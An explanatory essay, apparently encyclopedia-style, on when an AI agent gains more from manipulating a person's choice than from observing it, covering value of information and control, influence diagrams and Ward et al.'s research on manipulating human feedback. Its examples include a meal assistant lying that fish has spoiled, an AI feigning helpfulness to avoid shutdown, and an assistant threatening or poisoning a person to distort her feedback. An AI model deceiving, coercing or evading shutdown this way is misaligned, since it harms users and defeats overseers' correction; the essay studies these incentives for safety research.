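# Observing or manipulating: when an agent gains more from seeing another's action than from changing it

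## The choice between observing an action and changing it

When someone else is about to make a decision, an agent can often either leave it alone and learn from the result, or influence it to get a result the agent prefers. Decision theory measures the value of each option as a gain in the agent's expected utility. The value of observing, or "value of information", is the gain from seeing a variable before deciding. The value of changing, or "value of control", is the gain from setting the variable instead of leaving it to its usual causes. AI safety researchers compare the two because a machine that can learn its goals from people's choices can often influence those choices as well.

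Suppose a software assistant plans a user's meals. Tonight she will choose between fish and lentils, and tomorrow the assistant will order her groceries for the week. It has no record of which she prefers, but its best guess is lentils. It can see what she picks and shop accordingly, or it can steer her towards lentils, perhaps by leaving fish off the menu or falsely claiming that the fish has spoiled. Steering secures the dinner that the assistant currently rates higher. But her choice then provides no evidence of her taste, because she would have ended up with lentils whatever she preferred, so the assistant has to order the groceries using only today's guess.

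Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, state the principle behind such cases: an agent "will seek to manipulate the action of another agent" whenever manipulating is "more valuable than observing what this action would have been". The agent compares the two using its own beliefs and utilities. The assistant can doctor the menu on any evening, and the principle predicts when it will. It is not a moral rule, since someone who objects to the lie about the fish will object just as much on an evening when the assistant loses no information by lying.

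Read strictly, the sentence gives a condition under which the agent will manipulate, but doesn't say what the agent does when observing is worth more. Ward and colleagues need that case too, because they propose raising the value of observing so that the agent leaves people's actions alone.

In the broad sense, "manipulate" means to influence another agent's action, and the comparison requires only this sense. Ward (2022), in an informal summary under the same title, defines it more narrowly, as influence that also lowers the utility of the target (the agent whose action is influenced). If the user would have picked lentils anyway and loses nothing by the menu trick, the assistant has manipulated her in the broad sense at most.

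### Expected utility and belief

The agent compares two expected utilities. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. To get the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

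Suppose the assistant assigns a 60 per cent probability to the user preferring lentils and 40 per cent to her preferring fish, and a week of groceries is worth 10 if it matches her taste and 0 if it does not. Ordering lentils then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and ordering fish has 0.4 × 10 = 4. Without more information, the assistant orders lentils and is wrong in four cases out of ten.

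The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes between using the theory to say how people should decide and using it to describe how they do decide. The principle of Ward and colleagues describes how artificial agents do decide, and it holds to the extent that an agent maximises expected utility. A trained system may only approximate this, so working out the best policy helps predict the system's behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right.

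Seeing the user's pick helps because the assistant can update its belief, replacing its initial probability with the probability given what it has seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If 60 of a hundred users like this one prefer lentils, 40 prefer fish, and each picks her favourite nine times in ten, then 54 of the lentil-lovers and 4 of the fish-lovers will pick lentils. An assistant that sees a user pick lentils should put the probability that she prefers them at 54 in 58, about 93 per cent. If it sees her pick fish, the probability that she prefers fish rises from 40 per cent to 36 in 42, about 86 per cent, and the assistant should change its order. Observing has practical value here only because she might pick fish, since an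 observation that could not change the order would be worth nothing.

If the assistant steers users towards lentils and the steering always works, all hundred users pick lentils, but only 60 of them prefer lentils. Seeing a user pick lentils therefore leaves the probability that they prefer lentils at 60 per cent.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their causal models, defines every action as an intervention paired with a set of variables to observe. The agent values an action by its immediate utility plus the value of the information it brings, which is discounted because that benefit comes later. The agent can therefore choose between waiting and steering by comparing their total values. Waiting gives up some control over tonight's dinner for a better-informed order tomorrow, and steering does the reverse.

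### A barometer read and a barometer set by hand

The barometer, a stock example in philosophy, helps explain why the same pick of lentils counts as evidence in one case and not in the other. Low air pressure moves the dial and also brings storms. The dial has no effect on the weather, but because the two have a common cause, someone who sees a low reading has good reason to expect a storm.

If she turns the dial to "low" by hand, she has no such reason to expect a storm. The dial was linked to the storm through the pressure, but its position now depends on her hand. Philosophers and computer scientists call this an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. In the formal models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an intervention replaces the equation that normally fixes the variable with the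 chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. On a graph of causes and effects, this removes the arrows pointing into the variable but keeps those leading out of it, so interventions still have consequences.

Setting a dial by hand does not by itself destroy the evidence it gives, and this bears on the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* considers an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and then sets the dial to match. The dial still correlates with storms, even though she chose the setting freely. The evidence is lost when the setting is independent of the pressure, as it would be if she followed a randomising device.

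In the kitchen, the user's taste corresponds to the pressure and her pick to the dial. The assistant needs the pick because it cannot observe her taste directly. Any steering it does is therefore independent of her taste, and a steered pick is no longer evidence of what she likes. Nobody gains anything by turning a barometer's dial, but the user's pick also determines what she eats tonight, so there is something to gain from changing it.

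*The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook treatment, calculates this loss for an agent that gets a report of a possible fire and must decide whether to call for help. The agent can check for smoke, which lowers its utility by 20 units. Under the best policy, its expected utility is −22.6 (the figures are negative because they mostly measure losses). If the agent can make or prevent the smoke at will but can't see whether there is a fire, the figure falls to −23.2, because the smoke no longer indicates whether there is a fire. If the agent can see the fire before it sets the smoke, the figure is −2.0, and the whole improvement comes from seeing the fire. Controlling a variable therefore loses information when the agent doesn't know what the variable would have revealed. An agent that already sees the causes faces no conflict between observing and changing, so it has no reason to hold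 back on that account.

### Influence diagrams, and incentives that are absent or outweighed

Most of the research on this comparison uses influence diagrams, graphs that show what affects what in a decision and what each agent sees. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) draws the three kinds of node in their usual shapes: circles for chance nodes, which stand for facts that no agent in the diagram chooses; squares for decisions; and diamonds for utility (or "reward"). An arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. Any other arrow means one node affects another. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a diamond. If there are several agents, each square and diamond belongs to one of them.

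The kitchen diagram has a circle for the user's taste, squares for her pick and the grocery order, and a diamond for how well her meals suit her. Her taste has an arrow to her pick, because she knows what she likes, and another to the diamond. An arrow runs from the pick to the order, because the assistant sees the pick before it shops. The pick and the order both have arrows to the diamond, because tonight's dinner counts as well as next week's. If the assistant can also influence her pick, the diagram has a third square, for the menu, with an arrow to the pick.

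That last arrow opens a path from a decision by the assistant, through the pick, to the diamond. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable if and only if such a path runs through that variable. When the path exists, whether the agent has the incentive depends on the probabilities and utilities.

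An incentive can be missing for two different reasons. If somebody else writes the menu and the assistant cannot change it, there is no path and so no incentive. If the assistant writes the menu but gains more from seeing an honest pick, the path exists but observing outweighs it. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second its restraint depends on the numbers. If the weekly order shrinks or the assistant becomes surer of her taste, it may start doctoring the menu even though the diagram hasn't changed. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their graphical results do not help in comparing the strength of different incentives. A diagram can show that an incentive is absent, but showing that one value outweighs another requires calculating both.

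The literature describes incentives to manipulate in two ways. Ward defines an incentive as something that follows from the agent acting optimally, and by that definition an agent that gains more from observing has no incentive to manipulate. Ward and colleagues also write that a higher value of observing "reduces" the incentives to manipulate, which treats them as a matter of degree. The second usage is safer because it reminds readers that the pull towards manipulation is still there.

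The value of controlling something is also different from an incentive to control it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) repeats an older definition of the value of control as the most that a decision-maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable. A farmer might pay the wizard a great deal for rain, but she has no incentive to make it rain, in the sense that would predict her behaviour, because nothing she can do affects the weather. Comparing the value of observing an action with the value of changing it therefore predicts behaviour only where the agent can influence the action, and the value of changing it must count only the influence the agent actually has.

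### Learning a goal from a person

In the kitchen, the assistant does not know what it is supposed to achieve. Designers put machines in that position on purpose. A reinforcement learning system learns to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets the reward for each outcome. This function is easy to write for a board game but not for most of what people want from a machine. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, repeatedly. In reward learning, the alternative, designers leave the reward function open and the machine infers it from what people do or say.

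The model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed is now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot. They share one reward function, whose parameter θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only probabilities for its possible values. At each step, both players act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot aims to satisfy the person's wants without adopting them as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it aims for her to have coffee but doesn't want any itself.

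In this model, θ is fixed from the start, so the robot cannot change what counts as success by influencing the person's behaviour. Such influence can only leave the robot worse informed about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in an optimal pair of strategies using only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. The person's earlier actions therefore matter to the robot only through their effects on that state and that belief, and damage to the belief reduces the robot's reward, which is its only measure of success. In some other systems that learn from people, what the person says determines the goal instead of being evidence about it, so influencing the person can change the goal itself.

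When a robot and its user share a reward function, their goals don't conflict, though the robot might still steer her toward what it judges to be her own good, as the meal planner does. Ward and colleagues study a sharper conflict, in which two people each have a machine, and one machine may gain by influencing the other person so that her machine learns the wrong thing about what she wants. Ward points out that an assistance game treats the person as part of the environment, which lets the machine reason about how its own actions affect what gets learned. A machine can use this reasoning to plan a useful question, but also to prevent an inconvenient answer.

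Researchers disagree about how well the value of observing people can deter a machine from manipulating them. Ward and colleagues would rely on this deterrent, and would strengthen it by having the machine assume that different people want similar things, so that it can learn something from everyone. Everitt and colleagues show how designers can instead change a system's objective so that it gains nothing by influencing a person's opinions, however little it would learn by leaving them alone. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's summary, asked whether the deterrent was "a temporary solution at best", since a machine that has learned all it can about its reward will go on to manipulate. Ward and colleagues had already listed that weakness, along with the possibility that manipulating someone is itself informative, in which case the machine need not choose between manipulating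 and learning.

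## How the two values are calculated and compared

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, proposed measuring information by the profit it adds. He set out the method in "Information Value Theory" (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's information theory measures the information in a message by probabilities alone. Howard complained that, by that measure, losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally probable.

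He imagines a clairvoyant who will reveal the true value of an uncertain quantity for a fee. For each answer the clairvoyant might give, the decision-maker works out the best decision and its expected profit. She weights these profits by her current probabilities for the answers, adds them up, and subtracts the profit she could expect without the clairvoyant. The difference is the most she should pay for the clairvoyant's answer, or for any survey or experiment about the same quantity, since no real source could tell her more about it.

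In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If it underbids all its rivals, it earns its bid minus its cost. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise that only to 28/96. Learning the lowest rival bid would raise it to 54/96, because the company could then bid just below it, or stay out if it was too low to expect a profit.

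The same figures can be used to calculate the value of changing the rivals' behaviour instead of spying on it. If the company could fix the lowest rival bid at 2, it would bid just under 2 and expect a profit of 1.5, or 144/96. Fixing the bid is worth far more than seeing it, and loses no useful information, because in Howard's example the rivals' bids are unrelated to the company's own cost.

### Pricing control

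James Matheson, Howard's colleague and co-editor, discussed the value of control alongside the value of information in a 1990 chapter on influence diagrams. For control, the clairvoyant who reveals an uncertain variable is replaced by a wizard who can set it, such as one a farmer might pay to make it rain. On a diagram, the analyst values information by adding an arrow from the uncertain variable to the decision, and values control by changing the variable's circle to a square, which makes it a decision.

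*Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 2013), a 1994 conference paper that went online much later, reworks Matheson's example of a space agency that can send a lander to Mars or Venus. The mission has a 60 per cent chance of success either way. Success is worth 50 on Mars and 100 on Venus, and failure is worth 10 on Mars and −10 on Venus. Without further information, the agency should choose Venus, which has an expected value of 56. If it knew the outcome in advance, it would choose Venus when the mission would succeed and Mars when it would fail, which raises the expected value to 64, a gain of 8. If it could guarantee success, it would choose Venus and receive 100, a gain of 44.

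Ezawa turns this into a general method that starts by listing what the decision would be worth after learning each possible outcome. The probability-weighted average of the list gives the value of perfect information, and the highest entry gives the value of control. An average cannot exceed the highest number in the list, so by this method control is always worth at least as much as information. If that were right, only the cost of manipulating could make an agent prefer to observe.

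The method goes wrong when the variable is evidence about something else, and a later variant of Ezawa's own example shows why. In this variant, the agency considers the Mars and Venus landings separately, and their outcomes are correlated. A Venus landing would succeed with probability 0.923 if a Mars landing would succeed, and with probability 0.115 if a Mars landing would fail. An agency that learns a Mars landing would succeed should therefore send the craft to Venus, for an expected value of about 91.6. Learning how the Mars landing would go is worth 2.94 on average. Ezawa puts the value of controlling it at 35.57, which is the gain when the agency learns that the landing would succeed.

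A natural explanation for the correlation is that the same craft would fly either mission, so success on one planet suggests the craft is sound. If the wizard guarantees the Mars landing by clearing boulders from the site, the craft is no sounder than before, and the chance of success on Venus is still 60 per cent. The agency then chooses between a certain 50 on Mars and an expected 56 on Venus, so it goes to Venus, as it would have done without the wizard. On this reading of the example, information about the Mars landing is worth 2.94 and control over it is worth zero.

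*Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) treats observing and controlling as two ways of intervening in a decision problem, and corrects the calculation of the value of control. It describes interventions by their purity and quality. A pure intervention affects the rest of the world only through the variable it targets. Quality is a number from 0 to 1 for how well an intervention works. Quality guards against recommending control because a perfect version would be valuable, when the available version is slightly imperfect and worth little.

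Manipulation can easily fall short on both counts. The meal-planning assistant that lies about the fish may change more than tonight's dinner, because a user who discovers the lie may stop telling it anything. The lie may also fail if the user looks in the fridge.

### Doing, controlling and having something revealed

Judea Pearl's work on causation provided the terms to separate what Ezawa's method conflated. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010), Shachter and Heckerman distinguished three measures and illustrated the differences with an example about income tax.

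The *value of do* is what someone should pay to set a variable to its best value and let everything else follow. For income tax, that means paying no tax on an unchanged income, which most people would find attractive. The *value of revelation*, which they credit to Howard, is how much better off someone is on observing that the variable has taken its best value. Most people would be much less pleased to learn that they will owe no tax this year, because the most likely explanation is that they have lost their job. The *value of control*, in their sense, is what someone should pay to choose how the variable depends on its causes, which here means choosing the tax due at each level of income.

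Ezawa's figure of 35.57 is a value of revelation. It measures how much the agency's expected value rises when it learns that a Mars landing would succeed, including what that success indicates about the craft. The principle of Ward and colleagues requires the value of changing another agent's action, which is a value of do. It counts only the effects of forcing the action, and leaves out anything favorable the action would have indicated if it had occurred without intervention.

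Shachter and Heckerman's "control" is different again, as their demand forecast example shows. A company chooses its stock after seeing the forecast. Setting the forecast to "highest demand" brings in no customers, so they put the value of do at zero. Overwriting a forecast the company relies on would do harm, but the company can decline to intervene, so the value isn't negative. Choosing how the forecast depends on demand is worth something, since the company would make it as accurate as it could. If the forecast is fine-grained enough to track demand exactly, this control is worth as much as a clairvoyant who reveals demand. The kitchen equivalent would be to describe the dishes better, which influences the user's pick but also makes it better evidence of her taste.

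The three measures are equal when the variable has no causes in the model, or when its causes matter to the decision-maker only through the variable. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of exposure, which can cause infection, which in turn affects health. Someone who knows whether a patient is infected learns nothing further about her health from knowing whether she was exposed, so preventing the infection is worth the same as learning that it did not happen.

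### The formulas

Let d be the agent's own decision, A the other agent's action and θ an unknown state of the world that matters to the agent, such as the user's taste. The agent's utility U(d, A, θ) may depend on all three. Write E for an expected value, P(a) for the probability that the other agent takes action a when left alone, and a vertical bar for "given". Three quantities are needed:

V0 = max over d of E[U(d, A, θ)]

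Vobs = sum over a of P(a) × max over d of E[U(d, a, θ) | A = a]

Vdo = max over a and d of E[U(d, a, θ)]

V0 is the best the agent can expect if it neither sees nor changes the other agent's action. Vobs applies Howard's clairvoyant calculation to that action. The agent sees a, updates its belief about θ, and picks the best d for that case. For Vdo, the agent chooses both the other agent's action and its own decision. This expectation is not conditioned on A = a, because an action the agent chose itself is not evidence about θ.

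The value of observing is Vobs − V0 and the value of changing is Vdo − V0. V0 drops out when the two are compared, so an agent that must pay c to manipulate, in effort or in the risk of being caught, will do so if

Vdo − c > Vobs.

These formulas assume that the agent can either observe or manipulate, but not both. An agent that could watch one choice without interfering and then interfere with the next would need a longer calculation. The formulas also treat the other agent as a chance variable with fixed probabilities, rather than as a player who might notice being observed or manipulated.

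Vdo can be lower than V0, which means that forcing the action is worse than neither forcing nor observing it. This happens in the kitchen example if the assistant cares only about how well the food suits the user. On the earlier figures, she gets the dinner she prefers in 90 cases out of 100 if left alone, and in 60 if steered to lentils. The assistant rates lentils above fish tonight, but it should rate letting her choose above either dish, even before counting what it would learn from her choice. Steering her can be worthwhile only if the assistant gains something from lentils that doesn't depend on her taste.

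### Good's theorem

Seeing the action can never lower expected utility if looking is free, so Vobs is at least V0. The statistician I. J. Good published the classic proof in 1967. Ten years earlier, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. On the view Ayer was attacking, a horse's chance of winning given its jockey and its chance given everything known about the race are both correct relative to their own evidence. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good's answer was that someone who takes a free look before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't.

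Ramsey (1990) proved before Good did that free information is beneficial in expectation. His note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, stayed unpublished for sixty years after his death. Torsell identifies another precursor, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson that compares a gambler's choices among repeated bets with more and with less information.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the decision that achieves V0 d0. Its expected utility can be split up according to what the other agent does:

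V0 = sum over a of P(a) × E[U(d0, a, θ) | A = a]

For each action a, the agent that has seen a may still choose d0, so the best decision at that point is at least as good as d0:

E[U(d0, a, θ) | A = a] ≤ max over d of E[U(d, a, θ) | A = a]

Multiplying each side by P(a) and summing over all actions gives V0 on the left and Vobs on the right. The two are equal only if d0 is still a best choice after every action the other agent might take. Otherwise, Vobs is strictly greater.

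The argument assumes that observing does not itself reduce the agent's utility or change what is observed. It also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the standard rule and then maximises expected utility. Philosophers have constructed cases in which these assumptions don't all hold, and Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

Good's theorem ranks observing above doing nothing. No similar theorem ranks observing against changing, because Vdo can be higher or lower than Vobs. In two extreme cases, however, the order is fixed.

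At one extreme, the action matters to the agent only as evidence. The utility then depends only on d and θ, so choosing a adds nothing and Vdo equals V0. Since Vobs is at least V0, observing a is always at least as good as choosing it. Examples include barometer readings, demand forecasts, and any human feedback that has no effect except through what the agent learns from it. An agent that only wants to know the answers to a questionnaire, for instance, gains nothing by faking them.

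At the other extreme, the action is evidence about nothing else that matters. Seeing A = a doesn't change the probabilities for θ, so E[U(d, a, θ) | A = a] equals E[U(d, a, θ)]. Vdo is then the highest of a set of numbers, one for each of the other agent's possible actions, and Vobs is an average of them. Changing the action is therefore always at least as good as seeing it, before costs. Ezawa's method is correct in this case, which covers the simple version of the Mars and Venus problem and Howard's auction. The fire-alarm problem in *The Value of Information and Control* is another instance. An agent that can see whether anyone has tampered with the alarm has an expected utility of −20.9, and one that can decide whether the alarm is tampered with has −20.7. The advantage is small, but the agent loses no evidence by deciding, because tampering has no causes in that model.

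### A two-state example

Most human choices fall between these extremes, since they both cause something and reveal something. A small example shows when one effect outweighs the other.

The state θ is either 1 or 2, and the agent assigns probability p ≥ 1/2 to θ = 1. The other agent's action A is also 1 or 2, and it matches θ with probability q in either state. The agent earns 10 if its decision d matches θ. It also earns b if A = 1, regardless of θ.

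In the kitchen example, θ is the user's taste, with 1 for lentils, A is what she picks tonight, and d is the grocery order for the week. The bonus b is whatever the assistant gains from lentils regardless of her taste, perhaps a commission from the lentil supplier.

Suppose p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and b = 4. If left alone, the other agent chooses A = 1 half the time, so the expected bonus is 2.

- If the agent neither sees nor sets A, its decision is a coin toss worth 5, and V0 = 5 + 2 = 7.
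- If it observes A and copies it, it matches θ nine times in ten, and Vobs = 9 + 2 = 11.
- If it sets A to 1, it is sure of the bonus but has to guess θ, and Vdo = 5 + 4 = 9.

The agent does best to watch the action without changing it. But if it could not see A, it would compare 9 with 7 and would manipulate at any cost below 2.

When the bonus rises to 10, changing the action becomes worth more than observing it. The value of observing stays at 4 because the bonus does not affect how useful the evidence is, but the value of changing rises from 2 to 5.

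| Bonus b | V0 (neither) | Vobs (observe) | Vdo (change) | Better before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 9 | observe |
| 8 | 9 | 13 | 13 | tie |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 15 | change |

The example also gives different values for Shachter and Heckerman's measures. With b = 4, an agent that happens to observe A = 1 can expect 9 + 4 = 13, the figure used to calculate the value of revelation. An agent that could choose how A depends on θ, and then see A, would make A match θ every time and expect 10 + 2 = 12. An agent that forces A = 1 expects 9. Ezawa's method would compare 13 with the 11 expected from observing and predict manipulation. The correct comparison is between 9 and 11, which favors observing.

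### The threshold

The tie at b = 8 comes from a general formula. Take p below q, so that the other agent's action is a better guide to θ than the agent's own opinion and is worth copying. The probability that the other agent chooses 1 when left alone is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), because it may match when θ is 1 or fail to match when θ is 2. The probability that it chooses 2 is what remains, which simplifies to p + q − 2pq. Then

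Vobs = 10q + b × (1 − (p + q − 2pq))

Vdo = 10p + b

Observing wins if the first is greater than the second. Rearranged, the condition is

b < 10(q − p) / (p + q − 2pq).

At p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 the right-hand side is 4 / 0.5 = 8.

The numerator is the value of observing, because copying the other agent gets θ right with probability q instead of p. The denominator is the probability that forcing A = 1 changes the other agent's action. If the other agent was going to choose 1 anyway, the agent gets its bonus without intervening. If the evidence is equally valuable, an agent is therefore less inclined to manipulate someone who usually does what it wants.

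If p is at least q, the agent will stick with d = 1 whatever it sees. Observing is then worth nothing, so changing the other's action is better before costs whenever the bonus is positive.

When the evidence is imperfect, the threshold depends a good deal on how sure the agent is at the start. With q = 0.9, the threshold is 8 for an agent evenly divided about θ (p = 0.5), about 7.1 at p = 0.6 (the assistant's starting belief about lentils), about 3.8 at p = 0.8, and zero at p = 0.9.

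With perfect evidence (q = 1), however, the formula gives 10(1 − p) / (1 − p), which is 10 for any p below 1. As the agent grows surer that θ is 1, it expects to learn less from watching, but it also expects the other agent to choose 1 unprompted, and the two effects cancel exactly. An agent whose bonus for A = 1 is less than 10 will therefore leave the action alone however confident it becomes, short of certainty. This result depends on the example's simple payoffs, but it shows that growing confidence does not always favour manipulation.

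Costs and failures raise the threshold. With a cost c, the agent manipulates only if b is greater than (10(q − p) + c) / (p + q − 2pq). At p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, a cost of 1 raises the threshold from 8 to 10.

Matheson and Matheson's warning about imperfect interventions also applies here. Let b be 10, so that perfect manipulation is worth 15 and observing is worth 14. Suppose the manipulation works with probability s and otherwise leaves the other agent to choose as usual, and that the manipulating agent never sees which action results. Manipulating then has an expected utility of 10 + 5s, which exceeds 14 only if s is above 0.8. If s is 0.75, manipulating is worth 13.75, so the agent would do better to observe.

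The 10 in the formula is the amount the agent has at stake on θ, and the threshold grows in proportion to it. An assistant that will use tonight's evidence for two weekly orders instead of one has 20 at stake. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the supplier would then have to offer a commission above 16, instead of 8, to make doctoring the menu worthwhile.

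## The case that similar preferences make observing the better choice

In the two-state example, the assistant learned what to buy for its user by watching her choose. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli consider an assistant that can gain by interfering with a stranger. Initially, the stranger's choices reveal nothing about what the assistant's own user wants, so the assistant gains nothing by observing them and has no reason to hold back unless interfering would lose it more than it gains. Ward and colleagues propose building in the shared value prior, an assumption that different people's reward functions are similar. A stranger's honest choice then becomes evidence about what the assistant's own user wants, and interfering would destroy that evidence.

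### Two people, two assistants

Earlier research on manipulation in reward learning was mostly about one machine and the person it learns from. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post introducing a 2020 paper on the subject, a machine can manipulate what it learns even when it starts with a prior and updates it on evidence.

Ward and colleagues add a second team. Each team has a person and an assistant who share a reward function, as in an assistance game. They label the teams M, for manipulator, and T, for target.

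Suppose team M would do better if team T's assistant behaved differently. Team M's assistant can't give team T's assistant orders, but team T's assistant acts on a reward function it learns from its user. If team M's assistant can change what that user says, team T's assistant will work as designed but pursue a goal its user doesn't have.

An assistance game discourages a machine from interfering with its own user, but not with other users. When team M's assistant misleads team T's assistant about team T's reward, team T suffers from the resulting mistakes.

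### Which influence counts as manipulation

In slides from 2021, Ward defined an incentive to manipulate using two paths in an influence diagram. One path runs from the manipulator's decision through the target's decision to the manipulator's reward, so the manipulator may gain by changing what the target does. The other runs from the manipulator's decision to the target's reward, so the manipulator can change how well the target does. In the two-team version, the path to the manipulator's reward passes through team T's human and then her assistant.

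Manipulation requires a path to the target's reward, even though the manipulator only cares about its own. This requirement comes from *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007), which shows that four patterns of paths cover every case in which an agent has reason to prefer one action to another. The result assumes that no agent lets its behaviour depend on information that makes no difference to it. An agent may affect its own utility without going through anyone else's decision, pass on something it knows (signalling), control whether another agent finds something out, or influence another agent's decision by changing what is good for that agent (manipulation).

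*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) gives an algorithm that searches a diagram for these patterns. To find manipulation, it looks for a path to the target's utility that bypasses the target's own decision. A rational target already picks whatever is best for her, so the manipulator has to change what is best for her, for instance with a bribe or a threat. Under this scheme, a meal planner manipulates its user if it charges extra for fish, but lying to her that the fish is spoiled counts as signalling.

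A path shows that the manipulator can affect the target's reward, but not whether the effect is positive or negative, so both a generous offer and a threat meet Ward's 2021 definition. The informal summary of 2022 uses a narrower definition that excludes the generous offer, because it counts only influence that lowers the target's utility. Ward and colleagues use the term "cooperation incentive" when the influence raises the target's utility.

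This later definition relies on a notion of influence that Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) define formally in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. They start from a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. An agent has an incentive to influence a variable if it has some worse policy under which the variable would have had a different value, whichever best responses to that policy the other agents chose.

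In Ward and colleagues' running example, an AI system has an even chance of being aligned with a person's preferences, and only the system knows whether it is. The system chooses whether to help, and then the person chooses whether to shut it down. She earns 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or sparing an aligned one, and loses 1 otherwise. The system's payoff depends far more on staying on than on whether it helps, so in the equilibrium they examine, it always helps and she never shuts it down. If it helped only when aligned, she would shut it down half the time, so it has an incentive to influence her decision.

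Whether this counts as manipulation in the later sense depends on what we compare it with. In equilibrium, the person is right half the time and expects 0. If the system helped only when aligned, she would always be right and would earn 1, so its constant helpfulness lowers her expected payoff by 1. But if the system never helped, she would also learn nothing and expect 0. To judge whether this is manipulation, we need a baseline for how the manipulator ought to have behaved, which the "lower utility" criterion doesn't specify.

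A commenter on the summary raised a different difficulty, that defining manipulation as affecting a person's brain would rule out all communication. Another thought that requiring a loss of utility solved this. The first disagreed, arguing that from an all-knowing observer's standpoint, every action lowers someone's expected utility. This commenter conceded that the definition might work for a speaker with one listener if only that listener's utility counted, but concluded that it would still rule out "almost all communication-to-groups".

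A traffic warning shows when this objection applies. Suppose an app tells ten thousand drivers that a bridge is closed, and one of them has an accident on the detour. An all-knowing observer would have seen that the warning made her worse off. But given what anyone could have known, the warning helped her, so a definition that uses ordinary expected utility does not count it as manipulation. The definition still has trouble with a driver who already knew about the closure and had the detour to herself until the app told everyone else. The warning foreseeably makes her worse off in expectation, yet few people would say the app had manipulated her.

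The dispute over the word affects which kinds of influence a designer should want to prevent, but not the comparison of values, which uses only the manipulator's own utility. The threat in the vaccine game, for instance, looks more like coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes from manipulation. In later research, MacDermott, Belardinelli, Ward and colleagues list manipulation among the concepts that depend on intention. The 2022 definition doesn't require intention, and covers harm that an agent causes only as a side effect of its policy.

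### The vaccine game

The example in the paper is a hypothetical pandemic with two types of vaccine. A person's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, and her reward is

R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type. Someone with θ = 1 values only type one, and someone with θ = 1/2 values both equally. Each person states which type she prefers, and then each assistant makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. Team M's assistant can commit itself in advance to destroying all the vaccines unless team T's human says what it wants. In the informal summary, the assistant poisons her instead, so that she gives no feedback at all.

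Under the shared value prior, the assistant assumes that the two people's values of θ differ by less than some small ε. Ward and colleagues state that manipulation stops being optimal if team M's assistant adopts the prior with ε of at most 1/18. This bound comes from comparing the production plans. Fifty of each type are worth 50 whatever a person's θ. Ninety of type one are worth 90θ, which is less than 50 if θ is below 5/9. Ninety of type two are worth 90(1 − θ), which is less than 50 if θ is above 4/9. The mixed batch is therefore best for anyone whose θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, a range that extends 1/18 on either side of 1/2.

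If the user says "type one", her preference is somewhere above 1/2, and from that answer alone the assistant's best guess is to make 90 of type one. If the other person says "type two", their preferences are on opposite sides of 1/2. Since the two preferences differ by less than 1/18, each must be within 1/18 of 1/2, where the mixed batch is best. Team M's assistant can thus learn from a stranger's disagreement that its user is nearly indifferent, which her own answer could not show.

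Ward and colleagues do not spell out the payoffs from manipulation, so the figures from here on are a reconstruction. The reconstruction is based on the assumption that each person's reward counts the vaccines made by both teams, which gives team M a reason to care what the other assistant makes.

Suppose two people have opposite tastes, with θ = 1 on team M and θ = 0 on team T. Without the threat, each assistant makes 90 vaccines of the type its user prefers, and each user gets a reward of 90. If the threat makes team T's human say "type one", both assistants make type one. Team M's reward rises from 90 to 180, and team T's falls from 90 to 0. A target whose θ is exactly 0 gets nothing whether or not she gives in, but if her θ is any higher, she does better by giving in. Team M's assistant must be able to commit to the threat, because carrying it out would destroy its own user's vaccines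 too.

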